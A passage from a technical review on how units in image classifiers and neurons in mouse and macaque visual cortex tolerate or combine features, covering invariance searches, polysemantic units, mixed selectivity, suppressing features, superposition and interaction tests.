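If a unit were a perfect energy model, searches started from different noise would end at different phases, which would reveal the invariance. Real units are probably less regular. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell adds up the outputs of several simple cells with different preferred phases. If the weights of those inputs vary a little, the cell responds slightly more to one phase than to any other. In the simulation by Cadena and colleagues, such a cell's response stayed above 80 per cent of its maximum at every phase, yet four of six independent searches ended at the same image.

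Their remedy was to optimise several images at once, with a reward for being different. For a batch x₁, …, xₙ they maximised

L = Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term is the total response. The second favours images to which a separate model assigns a high probability P of being natural. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so the only way to raise it is to push the closest pair apart. For d they used the Euclidean distance between the activations that two images produce in the preceding convolutional layer. The procedure ran as follows:

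1. Fill each image with white noise, at the size of the unit's receptive field.
2. Move all the images along the gradient of L for up to 1,000 steps, holding each at a fixed norm.
3. Repeat the whole search with other values of λ, doubling it from 0.02 up to 20.48.
4. Keep the largest λ at which the average response stays above a threshold.

Cadena and colleagues set the threshold at 80 per cent of the maximum for the simulated complex cell and 90 per cent for trained networks. They chose these values by judgement, after inspecting the trade-off between response and variety.

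Using the minimum distance matters because an average can be high even when the images form two tight clusters. Six images on the circle of phases have an average squared distance of 2.4 whether they are evenly spaced or split into two groups of three at opposite phases. The minimum distance is 1 for the even spacing and 0 for the two groups.

On the simulated complex cell, the search with λ = 2 spread the images evenly over all phases. With larger values of λ, it began to include images that drove the cell poorly. For a simulated simple cell, there was no comparable range of λ in which the images became more varied with only a small drop in response.

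Cadena and colleagues then studied the early and middle convolutional layers of VGG-19, an image classifier. In one of these layers, the diversity term at least doubled the minimum distance between images for all 256 units, and increased it up to a hundredfold, while the average response stayed above 90 per cent of the maximum. A network of the same design with random weights showed much less invariance in every layer they studied, so the invariance comes from training. The hundredfold figure may exaggerate the effect, because it is relative to a batch made without the diversity term (λ = 0). If two images in that batch were nearly identical, even a modest spread would give a huge ratio.

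The varied images suggested two types of unit. Some responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. To measure this, the researchers synthesised a texture larger than the unit's receptive field, designed so that every crop would excite the unit. They then compared the unit's response to the crops with its response to the original batch. Other units needed a shape in a fixed place, such as a circle in the lower half of the field, but tolerated changes in its size and colour. Averaging two images from a shape unit's batch usually gave another image that drove the unit strongly, whereas averaging two textures destroyed the pattern.

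Units that scored high on the texture measure tended to score low on the averaging measure, and units in higher layers were generally less tolerant of shifts. ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, had far fewer texture units in its corresponding layers. The two networks classify images about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference in how their early units work.

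### Stretch-and-Squeeze

The batch search needs the gradient of the response with respect to every pixel, which nobody can obtain from a living neuron. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) describes a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that needs only the responses.

The search starts from random images and compares each candidate with a fixed reference image, usually the unit's preferred stimulus. It maximizes the *stretch* score, which is the candidate's distance from the reference, either in pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer. It also minimizes the *squeeze* score, which is the difference between the unit's responses to the two images.

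An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm proposes 50 lists, measures the network's response to the resulting pictures, ranks them, and uses the best 30 per cent to propose the next 50. A candidate ranks above another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If each is better on one score, the one with the smaller squeeze score ranks higher, so keeping the response has priority over moving away. A run of 500 rounds takes about two minutes on one workstation.

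Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 units in the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, each of which stands for a class of object. Stretching in pixel space produced images at an average pixel distance of 271 from the preferred stimulus, whereas two photographs of the same class are typically about 142 apart. The response fell by 34 per cent on average. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the preferred stimulus moved it a shorter distance, and the most extreme of these changes reduced the response more.

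They also did the reverse, looking for small changes with a large effect on the response. A change of distance 72, about a quarter as far, reduced the response by 111 per cent, to below zero. The effect on the response thus depends mainly on the direction in which the image moves, and cannot be predicted well from the distance in pixels.

A 34 per cent loss would leave the response below the 2018 study's thresholds of 80 or 90 per cent. But a synthesised preferred stimulus is a strict standard, because it can produce a stronger response in a unit than any photograph. Most of the invariant images still produced responses as high as those to the top 0.1 per cent of photographs.

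Stretching in pixels mostly altered the images' brightness and contrast. Stretching in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching in a late layer produced new viewpoints or several copies of the object. Tausani and colleagues call these descriptions approximate because, for example, stretching in pixels also changed the size of objects.

They next tested whether people can recognise the images that a network treats as equivalent. They made invariant images from photographs of 12 classes, using both the adversarially trained ("robust") ResNet50 and an ordinary ("standard") one. Twenty-five participants saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose one of the 12 classes. They recognised the robust network's images far more often than the standard network's (z = 36.6, where values beyond about 2 count as significant). They recognised the robust network's images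 best after stretching in pixels and worst after stretching in the late layer (z = 9.5 for the difference). For the standard network, recognition was best after stretching in the late layer.

The same test on six other network designs, each in a standard and a robust version, shows roughly how large these effects are. The table gives the percentage of images that these observer networks classified correctly, where guessing would give 8%.

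| Layer stretched | Standard network's images, standard observers | Standard network's images, robust observers | Robust network's images, standard observers | Robust network's images, robust observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 40 | 22 | 84 | 94 |
| Middle | 48 | 26 | 72 | 86 |
| Late | 78 | 64 | 72 | 89 |

Tausani and colleagues conclude that this kind of adversarial training does not make a network's high-level invariances more interpretable. That seems too strong. For late-layer stretching, robust observers still did much better on the robust network's images than on the standard network's (89 per cent against 64), and only the standard observers did slightly worse on the robust network's images. The decline with depth is also modest for robust observers, who did worst on the middle layer. The results do support the view that the robust network's advantage shrinks with depth,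 mainly because the standard network's images become much easier to recognise.

The decline is not a general effect of adversarial training either. Tausani and colleagues tested another ResNet50, trained against attacks that may change every pixel by a small fixed amount rather than attacks with a limited total size. As the stretched layer got deeper, this network's images stayed as recognisable or became more so, at least to observer networks trained in the same way.

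Nobody has yet reported using Stretch-and-Squeeze on a living neuron. An experimenter could compute the squeeze score from one neuron and the stretch score from others in an earlier area, but could record only a tiny part of that area. To imitate this limit, the researchers computed the stretch score from 100 randomly chosen activations out of the 200,704 in the middle layer and got similar images. They did not imitate the noise of real neurons or the limited length of a recording session.

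### Two-part invariance in the mouse visual cortex

With a digital twin, experimenters can use gradients and then check the results in the animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in February 2026, took this approach. The researchers trained a twin overnight on one day's recordings, used it to synthesise images, and tested these on the same neurons the next day.

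The researchers made 20 images for each neuron, using a modified form of the batch search. The loss penalised a response only if it fell below 85 per cent of the response to the preferred stimulus. Above that level, the loss depended only on variety, measured as the smallest pixel distance between any two images. All images had the same contrast. The researchers then converted the variety to a scale on which an idealised simple cell scores 0 and an idealised complex cell scores 1. This scale provides a baseline, which a raw distance lacks.

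Simulated cells behaved as expected, with a single phase for simple cells and many phases for complex cells. The real neurons were spread continuously between the two. A few looked like classical complex cells, and some responded well to any crop of a texture across their whole receptive field. Many had an unexpected property that the researchers named *bipartite invariance*. One part of such a neuron's receptive field responds well only to a fixed pattern, while the other responds well to almost any crop from one particular texture.

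The neurons' real responses mostly matched the twin's predictions. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75 per cent of the response to the preferred stimulus, compared with a predicted 85 per cent. To test whether any image close to the preferred stimulus would work as well, the researchers made control images that were closer to it in pixel distance than any of the varied images were. Controls made by changing the preferred stimulus in random directions produced 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and similar-looking patches from photographs produced 63 per cent.

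This shows that the neurons tolerate specific changes, but not that the changes divide into two parts. To test the two-part description, the researchers built new images from it, keeping the fixed part of the preferred stimulus and filling the rest with random crops of a texture optimised for the neuron. These images produced 86 per cent of the response to freely synthesised images. Images built as if the whole field accepted any crop produced only 31 per cent.

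The response depends on the content of both parts, so the part that varies still has to contain a suitable texture. When the researchers blanked out the varying part of the preferred stimulus, the response dropped to 33 per cent, and to 74 per cent when they blanked out the fixed part. Replacing the varying texture with one made for another neuron cut the response to 74 per cent, and replacing the fixed pattern with random patches of photographs cut it to 55 per cent.

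A simple classifier could use the activity of the surrounding population to tell two of a neuron's varied images apart, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent, where guessing gives 50. This suggests that the invariance is not just a trivial result of images looking identical to a mouse, whose eyesight is poor. The results were similar with models that correct for eye movements, and with recordings made with electrodes instead of a microscope. The main tests used neurons picked for the high variety of their images, but the researchers confirmed the findings on randomly selected neurons.

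Ranking photographs would probably have missed this structure. Of 41 million crops, only 0.006 per cent reached 85 per cent of the response predicted for the preferred stimulus, and only 37 per cent of neurons had more than 20 such crops.

The researchers also tested whether the brain's wiring could explain the invariance. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that neurons build tolerance by pooling less tolerant inputs. If so, a neuron that receives a connection should be more invariant than the one that sends it. The researchers used data from a mouse in which others had recorded neurons and traced their connections. From sender to receiver, the variety score rose by an average of 0.16 across 706 connected pairs, and by 0.14 in control pairs whose fibres ran close together without connecting. The difference between these increases fits the proposal, but it is small (p = 0.04) and based on only 19 sending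 neurons.

### How the distance measure shapes the result

All these searches reward distance, so they may show only the invariances that their distance measure rewards. For example, if the measure compares only how much of each spatial frequency two images contain and ignores where the stripes lie, Gabor patches of different phase would count as nearly identical. A search would then find almost no invariance in the energy model of a complex cell.

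Stretch-and-Squeeze provides direct evidence for the objection. The 77 units were the same in all three conditions, and only the layer in which distance was measured differed. A classifier given only the pixels of the resulting images identified which layer Tausani and colleagues had stretched, with over 80 per cent accuracy for the robust network, where chance is 33 per cent. The images differ partly because a change that the early layers discard produces no distance in a later layer, so stretching there does not favour it. Stretching in a late layer therefore mainly reveals the tolerance that arises between that layer and the unit.

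The choice of search can reverse a conclusion. *Metamers* are images synthesised to match a photograph's activations throughout a layer, and the search for them rewards closeness instead of distance. For the late layer of the standard ResNet50, robust observer networks recognised only 12 per cent of metamers but 64 per cent of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images. Tausani and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods' opposite goals. The image generator used in Stretch-and-Squeeze may also be partly responsible, because it tends to produce natural-looking pictures and the metamer search did not use it.

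Still, the distance measure only affects which images the search finds, and the neuron's response to each image is measured separately. If a neuron fires strongly to two very different images, it does so regardless of the measure used to find them. The objection therefore applies more strongly to claims that an invariance is absent. Cadena and colleagues applied their search to a network trained to predict neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, found only simple and complex cells, and inferred that these neurons probably have no other major invariances. The later search in mice found another invariance. The monkey result may still be right because the species differ, but a search with one network and one distance measure was weak evidence for it.

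One practical answer is to repeat the search with another measure. The mouse study replaced pixel distance with a measure of how differently the whole modelled population responds to two images. It also tried another search method and another design of twin. In a sample of 97 neurons, the new images resembled a neuron's original set much more than they resembled the sets of other neurons. This is reassuring, but the test is fairly weak, because any images that strongly excite the same neuron are likely to share its preferred features.

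Even a well-chosen distance measure doesn't show whether two very different images that drive a unit equally well contain versions of one feature or two unrelated features. Wang and Ponce found that, at every layer they examined, searches from random starting points ended farther from a unit's peak than searches that began at the peak, although both stopped at the same response level. They infer that the units have several separate peaks, assuming that a search could reach every image connected to its starting point at that level. Measuring the unit's response to intermediate images helps distinguish these cases, because a response that stays high throughout suggests a tolerated change, while a deep dip suggests separate peaks.

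## Units that respond to several features

One unit in an image classifier responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and also responds to cat legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it a standard example of a *polysemantic* unit, one that responds to several features with no evident relation. According to AISafety.info, a website with introductory articles on AI safety, cats and cars do not, as far as anyone can tell, share an underlying feature that would explain this.

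A unit can respond to two features without being polysemantic. The features may be versions of the same thing, the unit may need both at once, or one of them may lower the response. Papers often conflate these cases, although simple measurements can distinguish most of them.

### Five cases that are easy to confuse

Mixed selectivity, a term from neuroscience, has a linear and a nonlinear form. Suppose an experimenter adds feature A, feature B or both to an image that contains neither. The invented numbers below show the pattern to look for in each case.

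| Case | Neither | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are variants of one feature (invariance) | 0 | 1 | 1 | depends on the unit |
| A and B are unrelated (polysemantic unit) | 0 | 1 | 1 | depends on the unit |
| The unit needs A and B together (conjunction) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A excites and B suppresses | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Linear mixed selectivity | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
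| Nonlinear mixed selectivity | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A conjunction is easy to recognise because neither feature has an effect alone. A suppressing feature shown alone lowers the unit's response below its response to an image with neither feature, unless that response is already at its minimum. For example, a unit that computes max(0, a − b) returns 0 both for B alone and for neither feature, so the experimenter has to add B to an image that already contains A to reveal the suppression.

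Mixed selectivity overlaps with the other cases. In the linear form, A has the same effect whether or not B is present (it adds 0.5 both times). In the nonlinear form, A's effect depends on B (it adds 0.5 without B and nothing with B). This is an interaction, and it needs a formal test when the data are noisy. A conjunction therefore shows nonlinear mixed selectivity, and the unit in the table that A excites and B suppresses shows linear mixed selectivity. A polysemantic unit may show either, depending on its response when both features are present.

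### Cat faces and car fronts

The four measurements cannot distinguish variants of one feature from unrelated features, which makes the cat-and-car unit a hard example. A cat's face and the front of a car both have two shiny round shapes side by side above a horizontal opening. If the unit responds to that arrangement, a cat and a car are two variants of one feature.

An experimenter could test whether the unit responds to an arrangement shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars by drawing only two bright discs above a dark bar, and by covering the eyes and headlights in photographs. If the drawing activates the unit and covering the eyes and headlights removes the response, the shared arrangement explains it. If the drawing has no effect, this explanation fails, though there may be some other shared property. The unit's response to cats' legs already counts against the shared arrangement,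 since legs don't have it. The label "polysemantic" is therefore provisional, because it means that people have looked for a common property and not found one.

Measuring the response to images between a cat and a car also helps, but a dip may depend on the path taken between them. In the energy model of a complex cell, the patterns g₁ and −g₁ have opposite phases and both give a response of 1. Halfway along the straight line between them, the stripes cancel, leaving a blank image with a response of 0. If the stripes instead shift gradually in phase from g₁ to −g₁, the response stays at 1. An experimenter who tested only the straight line would mistake this invariance for two separate features. Before concluding that two peaks are separate, the experimenter should look for the path with the smallest dip.

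In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed a way to show a unit's features one by one. Their example was a classifier's unit for grocery stores, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront. A single search for the unit's preferred stimulus may mix the two in one picture. They therefore sorted the images that most activate a unit into groups, averaged the images in each group, and started a separate search from each average.

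This shows that several kinds of image drive a unit, but not whether they are related. Produce and shopfronts are two views of one category, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists the same work among studies that noticed units responding to unrelated concepts. Sorting would also divide the energy model's phases into groups, even though they form a continuous circle.

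*Curve Detectors* studies a family of units that respond to curved edges. The researchers searched for images that strongly activate these units. Even when they rewarded the search for producing different kinds of image, every image showed a curve. They call this strong evidence that the units are not polysemantic, in the sense of preferring different kinds of stimuli about equally. Units that are not polysemantic in this sense could still respond moderately to an unrelated feature.

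*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units in CLIP, a vision system from OpenAI, that are harder to classify. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comics and drawings of them, and to an image of the written word "spider". OpenAI compared it to a human neuron that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. An older classifier, Inception-V1, has a unit that responds to people's faces but, according to the same paper, not significantly to drawings of faces.

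The CLIP unit responds to both photographs of spiders and the word "spider", which have almost nothing in common as patterns of pixels but are related in meaning. Whether to call the unit polysemantic or invariant therefore depends on whether these inputs are compared by pixels or by meaning, just as the result of an invariance search depends on the distance measure.

### Mixed selectivity in neuroscience

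Rigotti and colleagues (2013) recorded from monkeys performing a memory task and introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* gives their definition as a neuron's capacity to encode a combination of internal and external variables. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* summarises their finding that a population's activity has more dimensions when its neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when each responds to a single condition or a linear mixture.

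A small example shows why the extra dimensions are useful. Suppose that a later cell should fire when exactly one of two features is present, and that it can only add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold. If its inputs carry a and b separately, or linear mixtures of them, its total has the form

S(a, b) = c + pa + qb.

For any weights, S(1, 0) + S(0, 1) = S(0, 0) + S(1, 1), so the two totals on the left cannot both lie above the threshold while the two on the right lie below it. Adding a neuron with the response ab solves the problem, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. *Neural population coding* notes more generally that nonlinear mixtures let later areas extract many kinds of information with simple weighted sums.

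Estimates differ on how common such neurons are. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) write that neurons in sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two areas it compared. The claims conflict less than they seem to, because the second paper tested whether neurons' tuning to the same stimuli changes with the task or rule, while Johnston and colleagues cover more areas and kinds of feature, and their "to some degree" includes weak interactions.

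Papers use the term "nonlinear mixed selectivity" differently. Johnston and colleagues treat it as another name for conjunctive coding. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* applies it to any interaction between features, such as when a cell responds to only one combination of them. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* uses it for cells tuned to several parameters, whether or not those parameters interact.

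*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses "mixed selectivity" for units that represent several unrelated features. He and colleagues list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as a single issue. But a prefrontal neuron that responds to a certain picture only during a certain task is not obviously polysemantic, because the animal has to combine picture and task to act correctly.

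### Neurons with an exciting and a suppressing feature

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire steadily while an animal looks at a grey screen, so a stimulus can lower their response as well as raise it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) looked for the images that raise and lower a neuron's response the most. The recordings covered 453 neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, and 394 in the later area V4, with two macaques for each area. In each session the animals saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different natural images for 120 milliseconds each.

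The researchers trained digital twins on the recordings and kept the neurons whose predicted and recorded average responses had a correlation above 0.4. That left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They then gave 1.2 million photographs the same overall contrast within the receptive field and ran them through the twins.

Some neurons responded strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. Others gave graded responses, above the baseline for some photographs and below it for others. The researchers measured this difference by skewness, which is high when a few responses are much larger than the rest. They called neurons with a skewness below 2 "non-sparse" and focused on them, though they found a continuum with no natural boundary at 2. Neurons with a higher baseline tended to be less sparse.

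For each non-sparse neuron, the researchers found the photographs that activated it most and least, and also synthesised one image to excite it most and another to excite it least. In V1, both the most and the least activating images showed edges and gratings, but they differed in orientation, stripe width, phase or texture. In V4, they showed contours, textures and combinations of colours. On DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgements, a neuron's ten least activating images resembled one another more than they resembled random images. This difference was significant for 281 of 315 non-sparse neurons in V1 and for all 168 in V4.

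Standard models of V1 cells might already predict this pattern, so the researchers screened photographs with a simulated simple cell and a simulated complex cell. A simple cell modelled as a linear filter responds least to its preferred stimulus with light and dark exchanged, and its least activating images did show the same orientation with a shifted phase. A complex cell gives almost no response to any image that matches neither of its two filters, so its least activating images had nothing in common. The recorded neurons fitted neither model. This control rules out two idealised cells but not every known form of inhibition. Physiologists have known for decades that a grating at right angles to a neuron's preferred orientation can suppress it.

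The recordings themselves provide narrower evidence. The researchers checked how each living neuron had responded to the test photograph for which the twin predicted the lowest response. Non-sparse neurons had responded below baseline. For sparse neurons, selecting a photograph this way was hardly better than picking one at random, because most images leave these neurons near baseline. The test sets contained only 75 photographs for V1 and 150 for V4, and the animals never saw the synthesised suppressing images. Separately trained twins did, however, also predict responses at the bottom of the range for those images.

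The researchers also propose that the two features are the ends of a graded axis. They measured how similar each of about 200,000 computer-rendered images was to a neuron's most and least activating images, then fitted a linear function of these two similarities to the predicted responses. In V4, this function explained 23 per cent of the variance for non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent for sparse ones. With random reference images, the figures fell to 4 and 2 per cent. Replacing either reference image worsened the fit for non-sparse neurons, but only replacing the most activating image worsened it for sparse ones.

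Similarity to the suppressing feature therefore helps to predict a non-sparse neuron's response, but the article somewhat overstates the fit when it calls the responses "approximately linear" along this axis. The twin's predictions contain no random noise, so the unexplained 77 per cent must come from features outside the axis, from nonlinear combination, or from a similarity measure that suits these neurons poorly.

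A feature that excited one neuron often suppressed another, even one in a different monkey. The researchers found the same general pattern in three visual areas of mice. They saw no regular relation, such as opposite orientations, between the feature that excited a neuron and the one that suppressed it.

One reviewer for the journal eLife questioned several steps:

- **Poorly modelled neurons.** The twin failed on about half of the V4 neurons, which the reviewer thought might cast doubt on the V4 results. The researchers replied that V4 tuning is more complex and that they had analysed only well-predicted neurons. This protects the findings for the neurons they kept, but the excluded ones may combine features differently.
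- **Contrast.** Giving all images the same norm equalises their effective contrast only for linear neurons. The researchers conceded that contrast may still play a part, particularly in suppression.
- **Unclear axes.** The reviewer asked what the suppressing dimensions are and how they arise. The researchers replied that suppression involves several properties at once, but they have not measured tuning to each property or identified the circuits.
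- **Human judgements.** DreamSim reflects human perception, and the neurons belong to macaques. The researchers cited evidence that the two species judge natural images similarly, and said that they were developing a measure for macaques.
- **Novelty.** Other studies had already shown that suppression depends on the image, and the reviewer doubted that "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance. The researchers added earlier work and argued that their finding is broader, because neurons in an area draw their exciting and suppressing features from a common set.

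The reviewer accepted the revision. It changed only the text and added no new analyses, so the objection about contrast in particular remains open.

### Images generated from descriptions

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to put the features of the same neurons into words. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Use the digital twin to find a neuron's 15 most and 15 least activating photographs.
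2. Have a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, write a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Have it condense each set of captions into a short description of what drives or suppresses the neuron.
4. Generate new images from the description with an image generator, Imagen 4.0.
5. Rotate, resize and shift these images to find the strongest effect on the twin's predicted response.

The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best resulting image reached the stated part of the range of responses to natural images. Random images were rotated, resized and shifted in the same way. The suppression figures include only non-sparse neurons.

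| Area and target | Images from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6 | 23.5 |

The gap between the columns shows that the descriptions contain information about the neurons, or at least about their twins, because Lad and colleagues did not show the images to any animal. They warn that the language model, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from data that overlap with the photographs used for screening, so the results may not extend to other kinds of image.

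Two explanations have been suggested for the weaker suppression in V1. Many different images may suppress a V1 neuron, in which case one description would cover only some of them. Or language and image generators may be too imprecise about orientation and stripe width.

Making a neuron respond strongly is much easier than predicting its whole response function. Lad and colleagues point out that, even among strong responses, exceeding the 95th percentile is a weaker criterion than matching the responses to the photographs from which the description came. The difference can be large for a sparse neuron, because an image may produce a stronger response than 95 per cent of photographs and still reach only a fraction of the maximum.

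A description can also correctly predict when a unit responds most and least but be wrong about how it combines features. Suppose a and b measure how strongly an eye and a snout are present. The units min(a, b) and max(a, b) both respond most when both features are fully present and least when both are absent. The description "an eye together with a snout" would therefore pass both tests for either unit, though it is wrong for max(a, b), which responds just as strongly to one feature alone.

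Judging a description only by its best image also lets imprecise descriptions pass. For a unit that responds to pets, "dog" is too narrow and "animal" too broad, but both would yield some images that drive it. Lad and colleagues found a related problem in a V4 neuron that responds to eye-like shapes. The description captured the shape, but the generated images did not fully reflect the neuron's tolerance to different background colours. A stricter test would use the description to predict responses to new photographs that span the whole range of responses, including the middle, and compare the predictions with the recorded ones.

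### Superposition, and whether to study units or directions

*What are polysemantic neurons?*, an article by AISafety.info, explains polysemantic units by *superposition*. On this account, a network that has more useful features than units represents the features as overlapping directions in the layer's activations. Suppose two units with activations (u₁, u₂) have to represent three features:

- cat face: (0.87, 0.5)
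- car front: (−0.87, 0.5)
- tree: (0, −1)

Unit 2 responds positively to both cat faces and car fronts, so its strongest images would make it look polysemantic. Trees suppress it, so it would also look like a neuron with exciting and suppressing features. A later unit can still detect cat faces by computing max(0, 0.87u₁ + 0.5u₂), which is 1 for a cat face and 0 for a car front or a tree. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0, 1) and the cat detector returns only 0.5, so superposition works best when the features rarely occur together.

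Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. With only two features, the directions could be (0.71, 0.71) for cat faces and (−0.71, 0.71) for car fronts. Unit 2 responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with detecting the other. Establishing superposition requires evidence that the directions overlap, which the responses of a single unit cannot provide.

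In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) claim more than their evidence shows. They showed CLIP 500 images of simple shapes in various colours and positions, and counted which features appeared in the 30 images that most activated each unit. One unit favoured circles and squares and the colours pink and red, which they took as proof of superposition. But every shape in their images has a colour and a position. A unit that needs a pink square would score highly for both "pink" and "square", so the count cannot distinguish a unit that needs both features together from one that responds to each separately. The researchers also looked at a few images with single objects, where the unit responded strongly only if at least one preferred feature was present. That result doesn't show whether one feature was enough, or whether the directions for these features overlap.

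If features lie along directions that mix many units, those directions may be better to study than the units. Klindt and colleagues compared directions with units in an early layer of a ResNet50 image classifier. They sorted images into 256 groups by the layer's activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction, and each of the layer's 256 units, by how similar its five most activating images were, as measured by a second network. The directions scored higher on average, and the researchers reached largely the same conclusion with three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain.

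The score is higher when the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike, so it would also be low for a unit with a wide invariance, such as one that responds to both the word "spider" and a photograph of a spider. The similarity measure's agreement with choices that people had made about units was moderate at best (0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Single units are also hard to explain in language models. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports an attempt to explain about 307,000 units of the language model GPT-2 with short texts written by GPT-4. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 units, or 1.7 per cent by the post's figures. Most units may be polysemantic, but it may also be that the texts were poor or that short texts cannot describe how features combine.

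Units have an advantage over arbitrary directions because the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. Klindt and colleagues cite this as a reason why some units are interpretable. Directions also depend on the method researchers use to find them. Lad and colleagues think single neurons are interpretable more often than people have assumed, if researchers test them on enough images. But their evidence concerns the two ends of each neuron's range and does not show whether one description covers everything in between.

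A direction may also have no influence on the network's output. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) show that two kinds of input can lie along clearly different directions in one layer and still have the same effect on the output, for instance if the next layer gives those activations a weight of zero. They propose a third option, which is to add up the gradients of all the outputs of a part of the network for each input, and look for directions among these sums instead of among the activations.

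The objection that a later layer may not use a direction applies equally to single units. Researchers who analyze directions instead of units also still need to study how features combine, because two features may add up, interact or suppress each other in a direction's response just as they may in a single neuron's.

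## How to tell whether features add up or interact

A unit combines two features *additively* if its response is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature:

f(a, b) = c + g(a) + h(b).

Two features, present in amounts a and b that each run from 0 to 1, add up if increasing a has the same effect on the unit's response whatever the value of b. Otherwise they *interact*, as they do in nonlinear mixed selectivity.

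### The interaction contrast

Four measurements are enough for a first test. Adding feature a to an input without b changes the response by f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). Adding it to an input that already contains b changes the response by f(1, 1) − f(0, 1). Subtracting the first effect from the second gives the interaction contrast:

I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

For an additive unit everything cancels and I is 0. If I is positive, the two features together raise the response by more than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is negative, by less. The five units that share a preferred stimulus at (1, 1) give these values:

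| Unit | f(1, 1) | f(1, 0) | f(0, 1) | f(0, 0) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The measure I uses only the extreme amounts of each feature, so it can miss an interaction at intermediate amounts. For example, the unit a(1 − a)b returns 0 for all four combinations, so its I is 0. But feature b raises the response by up to 0.25 when a is half present and has no effect when a is absent or complete.

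The continuous form of the contrast is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂a∂b, which measures how fast the effect of a changes as b increases. A smooth unit is additive exactly when this derivative is zero everywhere. Integrating it over all amounts of a and b gives I, so I can be zero even when the unit is not additive. For a(1 − a)b, the derivative is 1 − 2a, and its positive values at small a cancel its negative values at large a in the integral.

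The mixed derivative can also mislead if an experimenter measures it at only one point. For ab it is 1 everywhere. The minimum, the maximum and the thresholded sum each consist of flat pieces joined at a crease, and the mixed derivative is zero except on the crease. The crease lies along a = b for the minimum and maximum, and along a + b = 1 for the thresholded sum. Small changes around (0.8, 0.4) would show no interaction in any of these three units, so an experimenter has to vary the features over a wide range.

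### Output nonlinearities

The thresholded sum, max(0, a + b − 1), has the same I as the minimum and the product, but it only adds its features and then applies a threshold. The threshold is an *output nonlinearity*, a function applied to the summed input. Applying a different output function to the same sum a + b can change the value of I and even its sign. Squaring the sum gives I = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and taking its square root gives I = 1.41 − 1 − 1 = −0.59.

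Physiologists face the same problem. In a classic test of linearity, they present one stimulus, then another, then both together, and check whether the response to both equals the sum of the responses to each alone. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* notes that a neuron that adds its inputs perfectly can fail this test because it fires only above a threshold or its firing rate saturates.

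Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Later units receive the response after the threshold, so their input does contain an interaction. The cell described earlier, which should fire when exactly one of two features is present, could use the thresholded sum, max(0, a + b − 1), in place of the product, since a + b − 2max(0, a + b − 1) is also 1 for one feature and 0 for none or both. But to predict the response to intermediate amounts of the features, a researcher has to know which operation the unit performs. When a and b are both 0.5, the minimum is 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the thresholded sum is 0.

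### Contours of equal response

An *iso-response contour* is the set of combinations of a and b that give the same response. Suppose a unit computes a quantity s(a, b) and then applies a strictly increasing output function N. Two inputs give the same response N(s) exactly when they give the same s, so changing N changes the response on each contour but not the contour's position or shape. A threshold is strictly increasing only above its cut-off, so the experimenter has to choose a response above zero.

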